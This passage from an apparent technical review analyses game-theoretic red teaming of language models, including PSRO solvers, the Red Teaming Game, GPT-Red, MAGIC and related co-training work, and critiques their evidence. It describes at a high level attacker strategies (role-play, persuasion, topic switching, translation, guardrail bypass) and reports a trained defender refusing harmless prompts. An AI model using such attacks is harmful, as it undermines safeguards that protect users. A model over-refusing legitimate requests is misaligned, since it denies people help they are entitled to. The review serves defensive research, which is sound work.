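Anytime PSRO adapts the idea to trained models. In red teaming, a new attacker would keep learning against the defender mixture while a rule such as multiplicative weights moved weight towards the defenders that resisted it best. A new defender would train against the attacker mixture in the same way, and both new models would join the pools at the end of the round. The weights come from these training matches, so the method does not need a complete payoff table. The proof that exploitability never rises covers only the exact version,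 although the trained version rarely became more exploitable in experiments with poker and other small games. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends Anytime PSRO by adding two models per side in each round, the usual best response and the time average of a strategy that kept changing during the round.

### Rewarding variety

Once no attacker can beat the defender mixture, a loop with Nash weights stops finding new attackers to add, even if undiscovered attack styles would work against individual defenders. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this as a failure mode. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a pool with weak versions of all three moves already contains an equilibrium, so the loop never adds stronger versions that would better exploit an opponent who favours one move.

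Their alternative, rectified Nash, trains each model with positive Nash weight only against the models it beats or ties with. They reason that training rock against paper makes it more like scissors, while training it against scissors makes it a better rock. Similarly, a role-play attacker would practise on defenders that are weak against role-play instead of turning into another persuasion attacker. The method assumes a symmetric game, in which both sides draw from the same pool. Red teaming is not symmetric, so a developer would first have to define when an attacker beats a defender, perhaps as when it succeeds more often than the value of the game.

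Rectified Nash can also fill the pool with specialists if every model has a weakness that no other model shares. This is a concern with language models because an attacker might learn a string of text that works against only one defender.

Other methods reward a new model for being different. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes between models that act differently and models that get different results. Many methods try to enlarge the gamescape, the set of payoff rows that mixtures of the pool can produce. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) proves that its diversity reward always enlarges the gamescape. However, its version of fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only if the weight on diversity shrinks to zero.

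Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging a pool's gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary to make the pool harder to exploit. A model can produce an unusual payoff row by losing on purpose, and two different models can have identical rows. They also note that rectified Nash may settle without reaching an equilibrium.

Yao and colleagues instead reward a new model for its distance from every mixture of the existing ones. If π is the new attacker, *y* the defender mixture and *H* the set of all mixtures of the current attackers, training maximizes

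$$u(\pi, y) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \operatorname{dist}(\pi, \pi') ,$$

where *u* is the attacker's payoff, λ sets the value of being different, and the distance compares how the policies act instead of how they score. A persuasion attacker would then earn a bonus in a pool of role-play attackers even if its success rates were the same. The link to exploitability is that a larger set of available mixtures can only lower the exploitability of the best mixture in it. With language models, the distance has its own weakness, since an attacker could earn the bonus by paraphrasing old attacks in unusual words.

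### Separate solvers for training and evaluation

Weights that produce good new models may not be the right ones for judging the finished pool. Suppose a developer trains with uniform sampling and ends up with the six models of the example. The pool's uniform mixtures have an exploitability of 0.133, but Nash weights on the same six models reduce exploitability within the pool to zero.

Bighashdel and colleagues report an argument by Yongzhao Wang and Michael Wellman that researchers should compare pools with the same evaluation rule, whichever solver they used in training. Wang and Wellman propose evaluating each pool by its least exploitable mixture, with exploitability measured against the full game. Because pools only grow, the exploitability of that mixture never rises under any training solver. A smoother exploitability curve alone therefore does not show that the anytime method found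 better models.

Li and colleagues had a language model design a solver, which used different logic for training and evaluation. Their simplified version, which used one solver for both, generalized better. This result is compatible with Wang and Wellman's argument, which is about comparing pools fairly. A fair comparison of red-team pools would apply the same solver to each pool's table, then train new attackers against each defender mixture with the same amount of compute.

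## The Red Teaming Game and its solver

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to run PSRO on language models. Its last revision, from 2024, is titled *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Models trained against a pool of opponents did well against models trained against one fixed opponent. The solver's contribution is much less clear, partly because the first and last versions describe the solver differently.

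### A game on two levels

The Red Teaming Game divides a conversation into two nested problems. At the lower level, a model writes one message token by token. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the objective is to maximize the total reward for the finished message. At the upper level, each whole message is a single move. The attacker and defender take turns for three rounds, and each message depends on the conversation so far.

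The game is zero-sum. When a reply is toxic, the attacker gains points and the defender loses the same number. A safe reply does the reverse, and a neutral one changes neither score.

Because the points add up over the three rounds, the attacker can plan ahead. Suppose its second prompt draws a safe reply, so it loses 2 points, but the prompt moves the conversation to a subject where the third reply earns it 8. An attacker that maximizes its points from each reply separately would avoid that prompt, while one that maximizes the total would send it.

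The formal definitions are inconsistent. They give each token a reward between 0 and 1, but they also assign some messages zero or negative payoffs, which such rewards can never add up to. This does not affect the experiments, where a toxicity model supplies the payoff.

The definitions also allow a team of several attackers that share a payoff, although the first version mainly considers a single attacker. Members of a team take part in the same game, whereas the training program draws one attacker from a pool for each conversation.

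### The training loop

Ma and colleagues call their version of PSRO the Gamified Red Teaming Solver. All its models are based on StableLM-Tuned-Alpha, an open 3-billion-parameter model from Stability AI. The unmodified model is the first defender. The first attacker is the same model after fine-tuning on adversarial conversations, including a collection in which people tried to provoke chatbots. The judge is another copy with an added layer that outputs a toxicity score.

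The researchers train only adapters for each new model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the model. Training converges after about 20,000 three-round conversations per model. The code that manages the pools and the weights comes from OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms.

Every new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model, and every new defender from the unmodified StableLM, so a model benefits from earlier iterations only through the opponents it trains against. This helps preserve variety, because an attacker that collapses onto one trick cannot pass it on to the next. But skills do not build up on either side, so an attack that takes 100,000 conversations to learn may never appear, however many iterations the developer runs.

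It is unclear which weights the researchers used. The first version mentions both Nash solvers and uniform solvers based on fictitious play, and describes a loop in which each new model trains against a Nash equilibrium of the current table. The last version describes weights from linear programming, but its appendix states the training objective as an average over opponents drawn from the "population", without specifying weights. The OpenSpiel file the researchers adapted is modular. If they drew opponents uniformly, their results are evidence for training against a pool, but not for solving a meta-game.

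### A bonus for different attacks

When training an attacker, Ma and colleagues add a reward for enlarging the variety of the pool. They collect the text that each attacker has produced and turn it into a vector that represents its meaning. A matrix *L* then records how similar each pair of attackers is. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of this matrix, the diversity of a pool Π is

$$D(\Pi) = \sum_k f(\lambda_k) ,$$

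where *f* is an increasing function that flattens out for large values. The new attacker π maximizes

$$U(\pi, \sigma) + \tau\, D(\Pi \cup \{\pi\}) ,$$

where *U* is its payoff against the defender mixture σ and τ sets the value of diversity.

For two attackers with a similarity of 1 to themselves and *s* to each other, the similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1 + *s* and 1 − *s*. With *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), for example, identical attackers have eigenvalues 2 and 0 and a diversity of 0.86, while completely different ones have two eigenvalues of 1 and a diversity of 1.26. At a similarity of 0.5, the diversity is still 1.17, so the bonus discourages near-copies much more than moderate overlap.

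Unlike the payoff table, the bonus can distinguish two attackers that have the same success rates but use different methods. However, it affects only which attackers the loop trains. Once both are in the pool, the solver can still give either a weight of zero.

The measured effect on variety was mixed. In the first version, the attackers' semantic diversity fell somewhat as the loop progressed, which the researchers attribute to the constraints of an ongoing conversation, while diversity between the rounds of a conversation rose. To score diversity, the last version averages the cosine similarity of pairs of sentences. Similar sentences have a higher cosine, so a higher score means less variety unless the researchers reverse the result somewhere.

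They did not find a good way to encourage variety among defenders, because refusing is such a strong policy for that side.

### What the exploitability curve can show

Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the loop had reached an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Red Teaming Game. To support that, they would have to measure exploitability against newly trained opponents. In the last version, however, the formula defines each side's best alternative as a mixture of the existing pool, and the algorithm that computes exploitability takes uniform weights as its input in every iteration. If the formula and algorithm are taken literally, the curve shows how exploitable uniform mixtures are within the pool.

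The starting value fits this reading. Nash weights always have zero exploitability within the pool, so they could not produce a curve that starts at 6.2. A pool with one attacker and one defender also has zero exploitability, because neither side has another model to switch to. The 6.2 would then have been measured at the end of the first iteration, when each side had two models.

Under uniform weights, exploitability shrinks as the pools fill with models of similar strength, even if the models have stopped improving. Suppose the first iteration improves the attacker and the defender by a combined 12.4 points against every opponent, and later iterations produce models exactly as good as those from the first. With *n* models on each side, the exploitability of the uniform mixtures is 12.4/*n*.

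| Iterations completed | Models on each side | Exploitability within the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.8 |

The first and last values match the reported ones, although nothing improves after the first iteration. Ma and colleagues' models may well have kept improving, but that cannot be inferred from these two figures. Real progress can even raise the figure, because the gap between the best and the average attacker widens if the tenth attacker discovers a much stronger attack.

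The first version defines exploitability more broadly, as the gain from switching to best responses that a training method finds. If the researchers computed the curve that way, it would give only a lower bound on exploitability outside the pool, and its final value would mean that a new attacker and a new defender together gained only 0.8 points.

The payoff table allows a more direct check. Each new attacker trains against a known mixture of defenders, and its row contains its scores against all of them. The attacking side's gain from new training is the weighted average of those scores minus the old attacker mixture's score. The defending side's gain can be calculated in the same way from the new defender's column. Plotting both gains over 15 iterations would show whether new training was still finding weaknesses, without requiring extra conversations.

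### The convergence proposition and the implementation

Ma and colleagues state that their solver converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Their proof uses Leslie and Collins's theorem for fictitious play with approximate replies. In the proof, the replies are approximate because of the diversity bonus. As its weight τ shrinks to zero, the replies approach exact best responses and the theorem applies.

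This part of the argument is sound if training finds the exact maximum. If *D* varies by at most *B* between possible attackers, a reply chosen with the bonus gives up at most τ*B* of payoff compared with the best response, because otherwise the best response would have had the higher total of payoff and bonus. This loss goes to zero as τ does. But the first version calls τ a "tunable constant", in which case the loss may never disappear, and the last version's table of training settings gives neither a value nor a schedule for τ.

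PPO introduces another error, which the proof leaves out. Each new model starts from the same place and trains for about the same time, so there is no reason for its distance from a best response to shrink to zero, which the theorem requires it to do. The distance may even grow as the opponents become harder to beat.

The theorem also assumes that the mixture changes by averaging, so that each new reply enters with a small weight that shrinks over the rounds. Uniform weights satisfy this assumption because a model that joins a pool of *t* others gets a weight of 1/(*t* + 1). Nash weights may not, since a new model can get all the weight at once, as D2 did in the five-round example. The proposition therefore fits the uniform weights in the exploitability algorithm better than the linear programming described in the last version. The relevant result for Nash weights is the convergence of double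 oracle, which requires exact best responses as Lanier and Vorobeychik state it.

The proposition's condition on the step sizes is incomplete too. It asks only that they shrink faster than 1/log *t*. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on meet this condition, but they shrink so fast that the starting mixture keeps half its weight forever:

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

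Leslie and Collins avoid this by requiring the steps to have an infinite sum.

Finally, the models train on more than a zero-sum payoff. PPO also penalizes each model for moving away from its starting point, and the defender's objective includes predicting ordinary text, so the attacker's objective is not the negative of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues raise a separate objection, questioning whether the zero-sum payoff that the convergence proof assumes is desirable.

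Because the premises fail, the proposition describes an idealized procedure and guarantees nothing about the models after 15 iterations. The loop may still perform well, and the additions to the objective have practical benefits, such as keeping the text readable.

### Training on a pool or on one opponent

The clearest evidence for the method is a comparison of average toxicity in four pairings, where positive scores mean harmful replies.

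| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a fixed defender | The same fixed defender | +10.02 |
| Trained on a fixed defender | Trained on a pool of attackers | −6.90 |
| Fixed | Trained on that fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| Trained on a pool of defenders | Trained on the fixed attacker | +7.43 |

Both models that trained against a single opponent beat that opponent but lost to a model from the pools. The score changed by about 17 points in each case. Ma and colleagues attribute such reversals to mode collapse.

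Each pool-trained attacker restarts from the same fine-tuned model as the attacker in the first two rows. It also trains on about the same number of conversations with the same PPO settings, so its advantage cannot come from longer training. The pool as a whole, however, took far more training than that single attacker.

However, the comparison changes the variety of the opponents, their capability, and possibly how often the attacker meets each one, all at once. The fixed defender is the unmodified StableLM, which had never faced an attacker in training. The pool also contains defenders that had learned to resist attacks, and a solver may choose how often the attacker meets each defender in it.

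The four pairings also leave out some informative ones. Between the first two rows, the defender changes from an untrained model to a trained one, so toxicity might have fallen with almost any trained defender. The defender trained on the fixed attacker would have been a natural comparison. If it had also held the same attacker to about −7, the second row would be little evidence about the effect of pools.

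The baselines in the paper all face one fixed opponent, so they cannot separate the effect of keeping old opponents from the effect of the solver. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to run the loop three times from the same starting models: with all the weight on the newest opponent, with uniform weights and with Nash weights. Comparing the first two runs would measure the value of keeping old opponents, and comparing the last two would measure the value of the solver.

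A run against only the newest opponent matters because a changing opponent may produce much of the variety in attacks even without a pool. Liu and colleagues, who used no pool, had GPT-4o sort their attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks when the defender was fixed, but no tactic exceeded 30% when the defender learned too. Some of the narrowness that Ma and colleagues found in their baselines may therefore come from the fixed opponent rather than the lack of a pool.

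### The effect of several rounds

In one iteration reported in the first version, the defender needed about 16,000 prompts to reach a high reward in the first round, but only about 6,000 in the second and third. It took longer to learn from the human-written opening prompts than from the attacker's, perhaps because they were more varied.

The attackers learned to use the later rounds to change the subject. In the last version, GPT-4 sorted their attacks into 25 topics. When attacks on a topic seldom succeeded, the attacker was more likely to switch topics in the next round. One example opens with a hostile remark about fat people. An early attacker then asks directly for insults, and the defender declines. A later attacker asks about words it has seen other people use, and the defender suggests "porcine".

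Another example shows that the defender's training has the side effect of making it refuse some harmless prompts. The conversation opens with a request for help with a story about making illegal drugs. The early defender goes along with increasingly dangerous questions. The trained defender refuses the opening request, but it also refuses when the attacker switches to harmless prompts, first about a book on education and then about religion. Ma and colleagues present the conversation as a successful defence, and the judge would also rate it as one, because it scores only toxicity.

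In the first version, the researchers also trained defenders in conversations of one, two and three rounds. Longer conversations made the defender safer but less helpful, although they report that three-round training reduced the loss of helpfulness. The last version extends the comparison to five rounds and keeps the total at 60,000 rounds, so a defender gets 60,000 one-round conversations or 12,000 five-round ones. In the one-round setting, all the prompts come from the dataset and the trained attacker writes nothing. A difference between one round and three could therefore come from the attacker's presence as well as the conversation's length.

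### Attacks on other models

If the loop discovers general weaknesses, its attackers should also work on models outside the pool. Ma and colleagues tried four attackers on open models of the time: the fine-tuned starting model, the attacker trained on a fixed defender, and the attackers from iterations 5 and 12. The benefit was inconsistent, and in some cases the iteration-5 attacker did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from.

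One possible reason is that all the defenders in the pool are adapted versions of the same small model. They may share weaknesses that other models lack, even if they were trained very differently. Solving the payoff table cannot correct this, because the table contains no results for unrelated defenders. A developer could permanently add a few unrelated models to the defender pool, which would reward attacks that work more widely.

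The attackers also sampled words at a higher temperature in the attacks on open models (3.0) than in training (1.0). A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but at 3.0, a word that was eight times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely. This makes prompts more varied but less coherent, and it may undo some of what an attacker learned in training. The results therefore reflect both the training and the sampling method.

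Success in this test also depended on the toxicity model that had scored ordinary political headlines as harmful, so some of the apparent transfer may reflect that bias.

### What later work has kept

Later projects still train attacker and defender as players in a game, but the best-known ones have dropped the pool and the payoff table. Liu and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues with laying theoretical foundations for multi-round attacks by separate agents. Their method keeps the zero-sum game and the appeal to Nash equilibrium, but one model plays both sides and each attack is a single prompt. They also update all the model's parameters, and describe adapters as a compromise that earlier multi-agent training made because of limited resources.

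Paulus and colleagues kept separate models for the two sides, as in the Red Teaming Game, and gave up the zero-sum payoff. They train both models at the same time, because they consider alternating between attacker and defender inefficient and potentially unstable. Their method retains a trace of the past through moving averages. If θₜ stands for a model's current parameters, the averaged parameters follow

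$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_t ,$$

and the averaged models write the conversations from which the current ones learn. Paulus and colleagues found that this made training more stable. It resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but it blends old models into one instead of keeping them available as separate opponents. An attack that disappears from the average is lost, whereas a pool would still contain the attacker that used it.

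Another change is the type of equilibrium sought. *MAGIC* (2026) treats red teaming as a sequential game, in which the defender sees the prompt before replying. Its goal is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker would never send. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires good replies only where they affect the outcome. La Malfa and colleagues showed that a defender that always refuses can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but it cannot be part of a subgame-perfect one if answering a harmless prompt earns more than refusing it.

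Ma and colleagues also found that defence is easier than attack, so the defender tends to pull ahead during training. They hoped the pool and the diversity bonus would help the attackers keep up. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses the same imbalance without a meta-solver. It first trains the attacker alone on a curriculum, so that the defender does not dominate when the two later train together.

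## What measured tables of attackers against defenders show

Solving a payoff table is worthwhile only if no single attacker is the best choice. Several research groups have published tables of attack success rates between models from different stages of training, and in most of them the newest models do best. The clearest exception is a table that includes a defender from outside the training run.

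### Cycles between unlike sides

A cycle in red teaming is a chain of best replies that returns to its start: an attacker, the defender that best resists it, the attacker that does best against that defender, and so on. The chain alternates between the two sides because attackers never play against other attackers. The game with role-play and persuasion has a cycle of four models. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, both players choose from the same moves, so a cycle is a loop in which each move beats the next.

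Every table without a saddle point contains a cycle. The table has finitely many models, so a chain of best replies must eventually come back to one it has already visited, unless it stops at two models that are best replies to each other, which is a saddle point. However, a table can have both, as in this invented example:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
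| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A chain of best replies starting at A goes to D2, B, D1 and back to A. But C and D3 are best replies to each other, and the equilibrium puts all the weight on them. A cycle is therefore not enough to show that mixing helps. The grid must also have no saddle point, meaning that the best guarantee from a single attacker is lower than the best guarantee from a single defender.

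Published tables are often incomplete, but two shortcuts help in checking them for a saddle point. A table has a saddle point if a single attacker is best against every defender, or a single defender is best against every attacker. To check whether the newest pair is a saddle point, one needs only the newest attacker's row and the newest defender's column.

### The Red Teaming Game grid

Ma and colleagues measured attack success between attackers and defenders from different iterations, separately for each of the three rounds of conversation. In the first round, which compares only the defenders, success fell from 52% against the untrained defender to 1% against the last one. For the later rounds, they give approximate results for the corners of the grid:

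| | Untrained defender | Last defender |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 40% | Close to 0% |
| Last attacker | 70% | About 10% |

Among these four models, the last attacker and the last defender form a saddle point, because each does better than the earlier one against both opponents. Training the attacker adds 30 points against the untrained defender but only about 10 against the last one.

The corners of the grid leave out the intermediate attackers and defenders. The newest pair would still be a saddle point of the full grid if no earlier attacker exceeded 10% against the newest defender and no earlier defender held the newest attacker below 10%. Ma and colleagues describe success as rising with later attackers and falling with later defenders, which suggests that both conditions roughly hold.

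Their tests of four attackers against eight open models form another grid. In the third round, the attacker from iteration 12 had the highest success rate against every model, from 11% against Llama-2-7B to 56% against OpenChat and Zephyr. A solver would therefore give that attacker all the weight, even though the order of the other three varied by model.

The comparison of pool training with training on one opponent covers only four of the nine possible attacker-defender pairings, and no two attackers face the same two defenders, so it cannot show whether there is a cycle.

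### The spinning-top claim

Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the game is full of cycles. They argue that it has the shape of a spinning top, an idea from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020). The top's height represents a strategy's overall strength, and its width at that height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. Middling strategies often beat one another in circles, while the strongest rarely do. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in all nine games they analysed. If red teaming had this shape too, a developer would need a varied pool to get past the wide middle, and Ma and colleagues use the claim to justify their own pool.

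Their evidence is that the variance of the payoffs rose during the first part of the run and then fell. They also plot the standard deviation, which adds no information because it is the square root of the variance.

Variance measures how widely payoffs are spread, regardless of which models produced them. The game with role-play and persuasion has a cycle, and its entries are 10%, 50%, 40% and 20%. Rearranging the same four numbers so that one attacker scores 20% and 10% and the other 50% and 40% leaves the variance unchanged but removes the cycle, because the second attacker is then always better.

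Steady progress followed by a plateau can also produce the reported pattern. Suppose each side's strength rises by one point in each of the first four iterations and then stays the same. Suppose also that the payoff is the attacker's strength minus the defender's. All defenders then rank the attackers in the same order, so there are no cycles at any stage.

| Models on each side | Variance of the payoff table |
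|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 |

The variance rises while the pool fills with models of different strength, and falls once most of them are equally good. The variance of individual outcomes can also rise and then fall. For an attack that either succeeds or fails, with success rate *p*, it is *p*(1 − *p*), which goes from 0.21 to 0.25 to 0.09 as *p* falls from 70% to 50% to 10%.

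The spinning-top hypothesis also concerns symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Applying it to red teaming would first require a symmetric version of the game. For example, each player could field one attacker and one defender, and score its own attacker's success rate minus its opponent's. One could then measure the amount of cycling at each level of strength directly. *JiangJun* (2023) measures this for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using a payoff matrix built from more than 10,000 recorded games, and finds more cycling at middle levels of strength. Ma and colleagues had a payoff table that would have allowed a similar test. Until someone runs one, the hypothesis remains a conjecture for red teaming, and the corners of Ma and colleagues' grid do not support it.

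### GPT-Red's two grids

Wallace and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of their attacker, GPT-Red, against earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. The attacker tried to make the defender break a high-priority instruction. With few exceptions, later attackers did better against all the defender checkpoints. If the newest attacker is the best against every defender checkpoint, the table of results has a saddle point and a solver would use only that attacker.

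Another of their experiments seems to support variety. They trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks it had found against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. Many groups of attacks were less effective on the other defenders, so success against one defender did not reliably predict success against the rest.

If each row of a table is a set of attacks found against one defender, best replies can cycle. This happens when every defender is most vulnerable to the attacks written for it and, for each set of attacks, some other defender resists better than the original target. The best reply to a set of attacks is then always a different defender, which is most vulnerable to a different set, so the table has no saddle point. It would have one if some defender resisted even its own set better than the others do. Overall robustness does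 differ between models, since attacks from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often against older GPT-5 models.

The two grids are compatible because one scores attackers and the other scores single attacks. GPT-Red can query a defender before it submits an attack, so it can use a different attack on each one. In the three-by-three example from earlier sections, let A, B and C be attacks instead of attackers, and add an attacker that tries all three and submits the one that works best:

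| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attack C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Adaptive attacker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No fixed attack is best against every defender, but the adaptive attacker always matches or beats all of them. The solver gives it all the weight, so the variety that a mixture of attackers would have supplied now comes from one model. The adaptive attacker and D3 form a saddle point at 40%.

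This holds only while the attacker can still use all its attacks. If further training made it lose B, its success rate against D2 would drop to 20%, and an older checkpoint that still had B would be useful again. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained without a learning defender did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more prone to mode collapse. A developer who relies on the newest attacker should therefore keep testing it against old defenders.

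The replay experiment may also overstate how specialised the attacks are. Language models sample their words at random, so some attacks that worked once were lucky, and the success rate would fall somewhat even if the attacks were replayed on the original target. Isolating the effect of changing defenders requires comparing against that replay.

### Other runs in which the newest models win

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, trained an attacker that writes whole tasks for a tool-using agent, including the user's request and what the tools return. In their grid, each attacker wrote a fixed set of tasks from the same 100 starting points, and every defender faced that same set. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, and later defenders were less vulnerable to every attacker.

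| | Original defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker before co-training | 55.81% | Lower than 55.81% |
| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

The final pair is the saddle point of the whole grid. The final attacker also outperformed the starting attacker on four models outside the run. For example, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5.

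In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a program with a growing collection of strategies, and the defender is a guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts. When one strategy fails, the program draws another from a table of probabilities and applies it on top of the current prompt. It updates the table after each result. Both sides got better against earlier versions of each other. With 150 strategies, the attacker got past the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time. Much of this progress is built into the method, because the collection keeps its effective strategies and so a later attacker can do almost anything an earlier one could.

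Something similar applies to checkpoints of a single model that trains continuously, as in GPT-Red and AgentSafeEvo, because each attacker starts with the skills of the one before. These grids are weaker evidence about pools of attackers trained separately. The Red Teaming Game comes closer to that case because it trains each attacker from the same starting model, but it publishes figures only for the corners of its grid.

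Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *CoER* that the ranking of six attackers changed with the defender. They trained an attacker and a defender on prompt injection, then fine-tuned the defender on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. Against the original defender, attack success rose from 38.80% for the untrained attacker to 49.55% after supervised training and 65.65% after reinforcement learning.

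The final defender held all six attackers to success rates between 0.18% and 0.47%, compared with 15.10% to 31.29% for a defender that continued reinforcement learning instead. If one defender is best against every attacker, the table has a saddle point however the attackers rank. The attackers' order against the final defender is also nearly meaningless, because those rates would amount to between two and six successful attacks out of 1,187 test cases.

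### MAGIC, and a cycle with an outside model

One of several grids in *MAGIC* compares attacker and defender checkpoints on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improves early in training, the defender then catches up, and the results level off. The paper describes this as an equilibrium, but a plateau could also mean that training had stopped finding improvements.

Another grid compares the trained attacker with its untrained base model on five defenders, using 600 requests. The trained attacker did better against four of them, for example 58.00% compared with 37.33% on Qwen2.5-7B. It did slightly worse against the defender it had trained with, at 9.00% compared with 10.50%. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.7 points. Even if the difference is real, it creates no cycle, because the trained defender is the best choice against both attackers.

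A cycle does appear in a test of published attack methods. The table below shows three of these methods against two defenders. AutoDAN mutates and recombines prompts, TAP searches through a branching tree of rewrites, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of reusable strategies.

| | MAGIC defender (7 billion parameters) | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| TAP | 35.6% | 40.6% |
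| AutoDAN-Turbo | 54.7% | 35.0% |

The best reply to AutoDAN is the MAGIC defender, the best reply to that defender is AutoDAN-Turbo, the best reply to AutoDAN-Turbo is Gemini, and the best reply to Gemini is AutoDAN again. The full table of six attacks and six defenders has no saddle point, because the best single attack, TAP, guarantees a success rate of only 35.6%, while the best single defender, Gemini, guarantees only that no attack exceeds 44.4%. With 320 requests per cell, each entry has a standard error of at most 2.8 points, so the gaps of about 20 points between MAGIC and Gemini are unlikely to be due to chance.

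Solving the table gives AutoDAN and AutoDAN-Turbo about half the weight each, and the defending side uses Gemini 76% of the time and the MAGIC defender 24%. Attacks then succeed 39.7% of the time. TAP gets no weight, but it would score only 0.2 points less against this mix of defenders, so the difference between TAP and AutoDAN is within measurement error. The paper gives no result for the GCG attack against Gemini. The cycle remains whatever that result is, because GCG succeeds only 11% of the time against the MAGIC defender. The weights would change only if GCG succeeded more than about 48% of the time against Gemini.

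Without Gemini, the cycle disappears, and AutoDAN-Turbo and the MAGIC defender form a saddle point at 54.7%. The tables for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have saddle points even with Gemini included. So only one of the three tables has a cycle, and that cycle depends on a model with a different origin and different weaknesses. A developer who fills a pool only with checkpoints from one run may miss such cycles. A real adversary's methods may also differ from the pool's as much as Gemini differs from the MAGIC defender.

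### What a grid has to report

According to *ACEA* (2026), research on co-training lacks a common arena in which any attacker can be tested against any defender. Even without one, researchers could make their own tables of attackers against defenders much more informative.

Papers that report these tables should publish a number for every attacker-defender pair. A heatmap shows general trends, but the saddle-point test depends on the lowest entry in each row and the highest in each column, and readers cannot tell 9% from 10.5% by colour. Nor can they tell from a description such as "nearly monotonic" whether the exceptions involve the newest models, where they could change the result.

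Each cell also needs its number of trials and an error estimate. When success rates are near 30%, a 5-point gap between two cells is twice its standard error only with about 700 independent conversations per cell. A cycle of four models requires four such gaps to have the right sign. Ma and colleagues found that success in one round of a conversation made success in the next more likely, so three rounds give less information than three independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues count only the cases in which the agent reaches the planted instruction, so different cells may cover different cases.

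The table should show whether each attacker adapts to the defender or replays fixed attacks, because the same models can form a cycle in one case and have a saddle point in the other.

Average success rates can also hide differences in which cases each attacker wins. Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every case. The share of cases in which the final defender was beaten at least once rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after eight. Part of that increase may come from different attackers finding different weaknesses, and part from repeated tries. Giving a single attacker eight attempts would show how much repetition alone achieves.

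Researchers should solve the table and publish the weights, along with how much they vary when the recorded conversations are resampled. If the newest attacker gets all the weight in 95% of the resampled tables, the solver adds little for that pool. If the weight shifts among several attackers with similar scores from one resampled table to the next, there is not yet enough data to distinguish a real cycle from noise.

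## Mixing attackers and attack styles without a payoff table

Most systems that now train a language model against attackers don't build a payoff table. Some use only the newest opponent, while others keep old attacks or old models, or replay prompts that the defender has failed on. A developer with a single defender and several attack styles must also decide how to weight the styles, and one common method is a solver from the earlier sections.

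### Training against the newest opponent

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender, so each role always faces the current version of the other, never an older one. The two roles push the same parameters in opposite directions, so Liu and colleagues normalize the learning signal separately for each role, which they found critical. The defender's input never includes the attacker's private reasoning. On models that already had safety training, the method cut attack success rates by up to 95%.

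*MAGIC* alternates between training a defender against a frozen attacker for a number of steps and training the attacker against the frozen defender. This is iterated best response with short turns. Before the game, the attacker learns from 8,800 rewritten harmful requests that cover 20 strategies, including role-play and persuasion. During the game, it began to combine strategies in a single prompt, which weights over separate styles could not do. For example, it asked for a role-play and translated the whole request into French.

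On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC lowered the attack success rate on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reached 25.5%. In a test of attacks over several turns, which tried ten strategies for each harmful request, at least one strategy still worked for 85.4% of the requests, down from 94.9% before training.

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also alternates between training two models, an attacker and a defender. It is named after group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others written for the same request. When the attacker trains alone, it starts with single prompts and moves on to conversations in which it sees each reply before writing the next prompt. A judge scores every turn, so a prompt that draws a refusal receives almost no reward even if a later one succeeds. When the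 defender trains, some of the requests are harmless, and it is rewarded for answering them helpfully.

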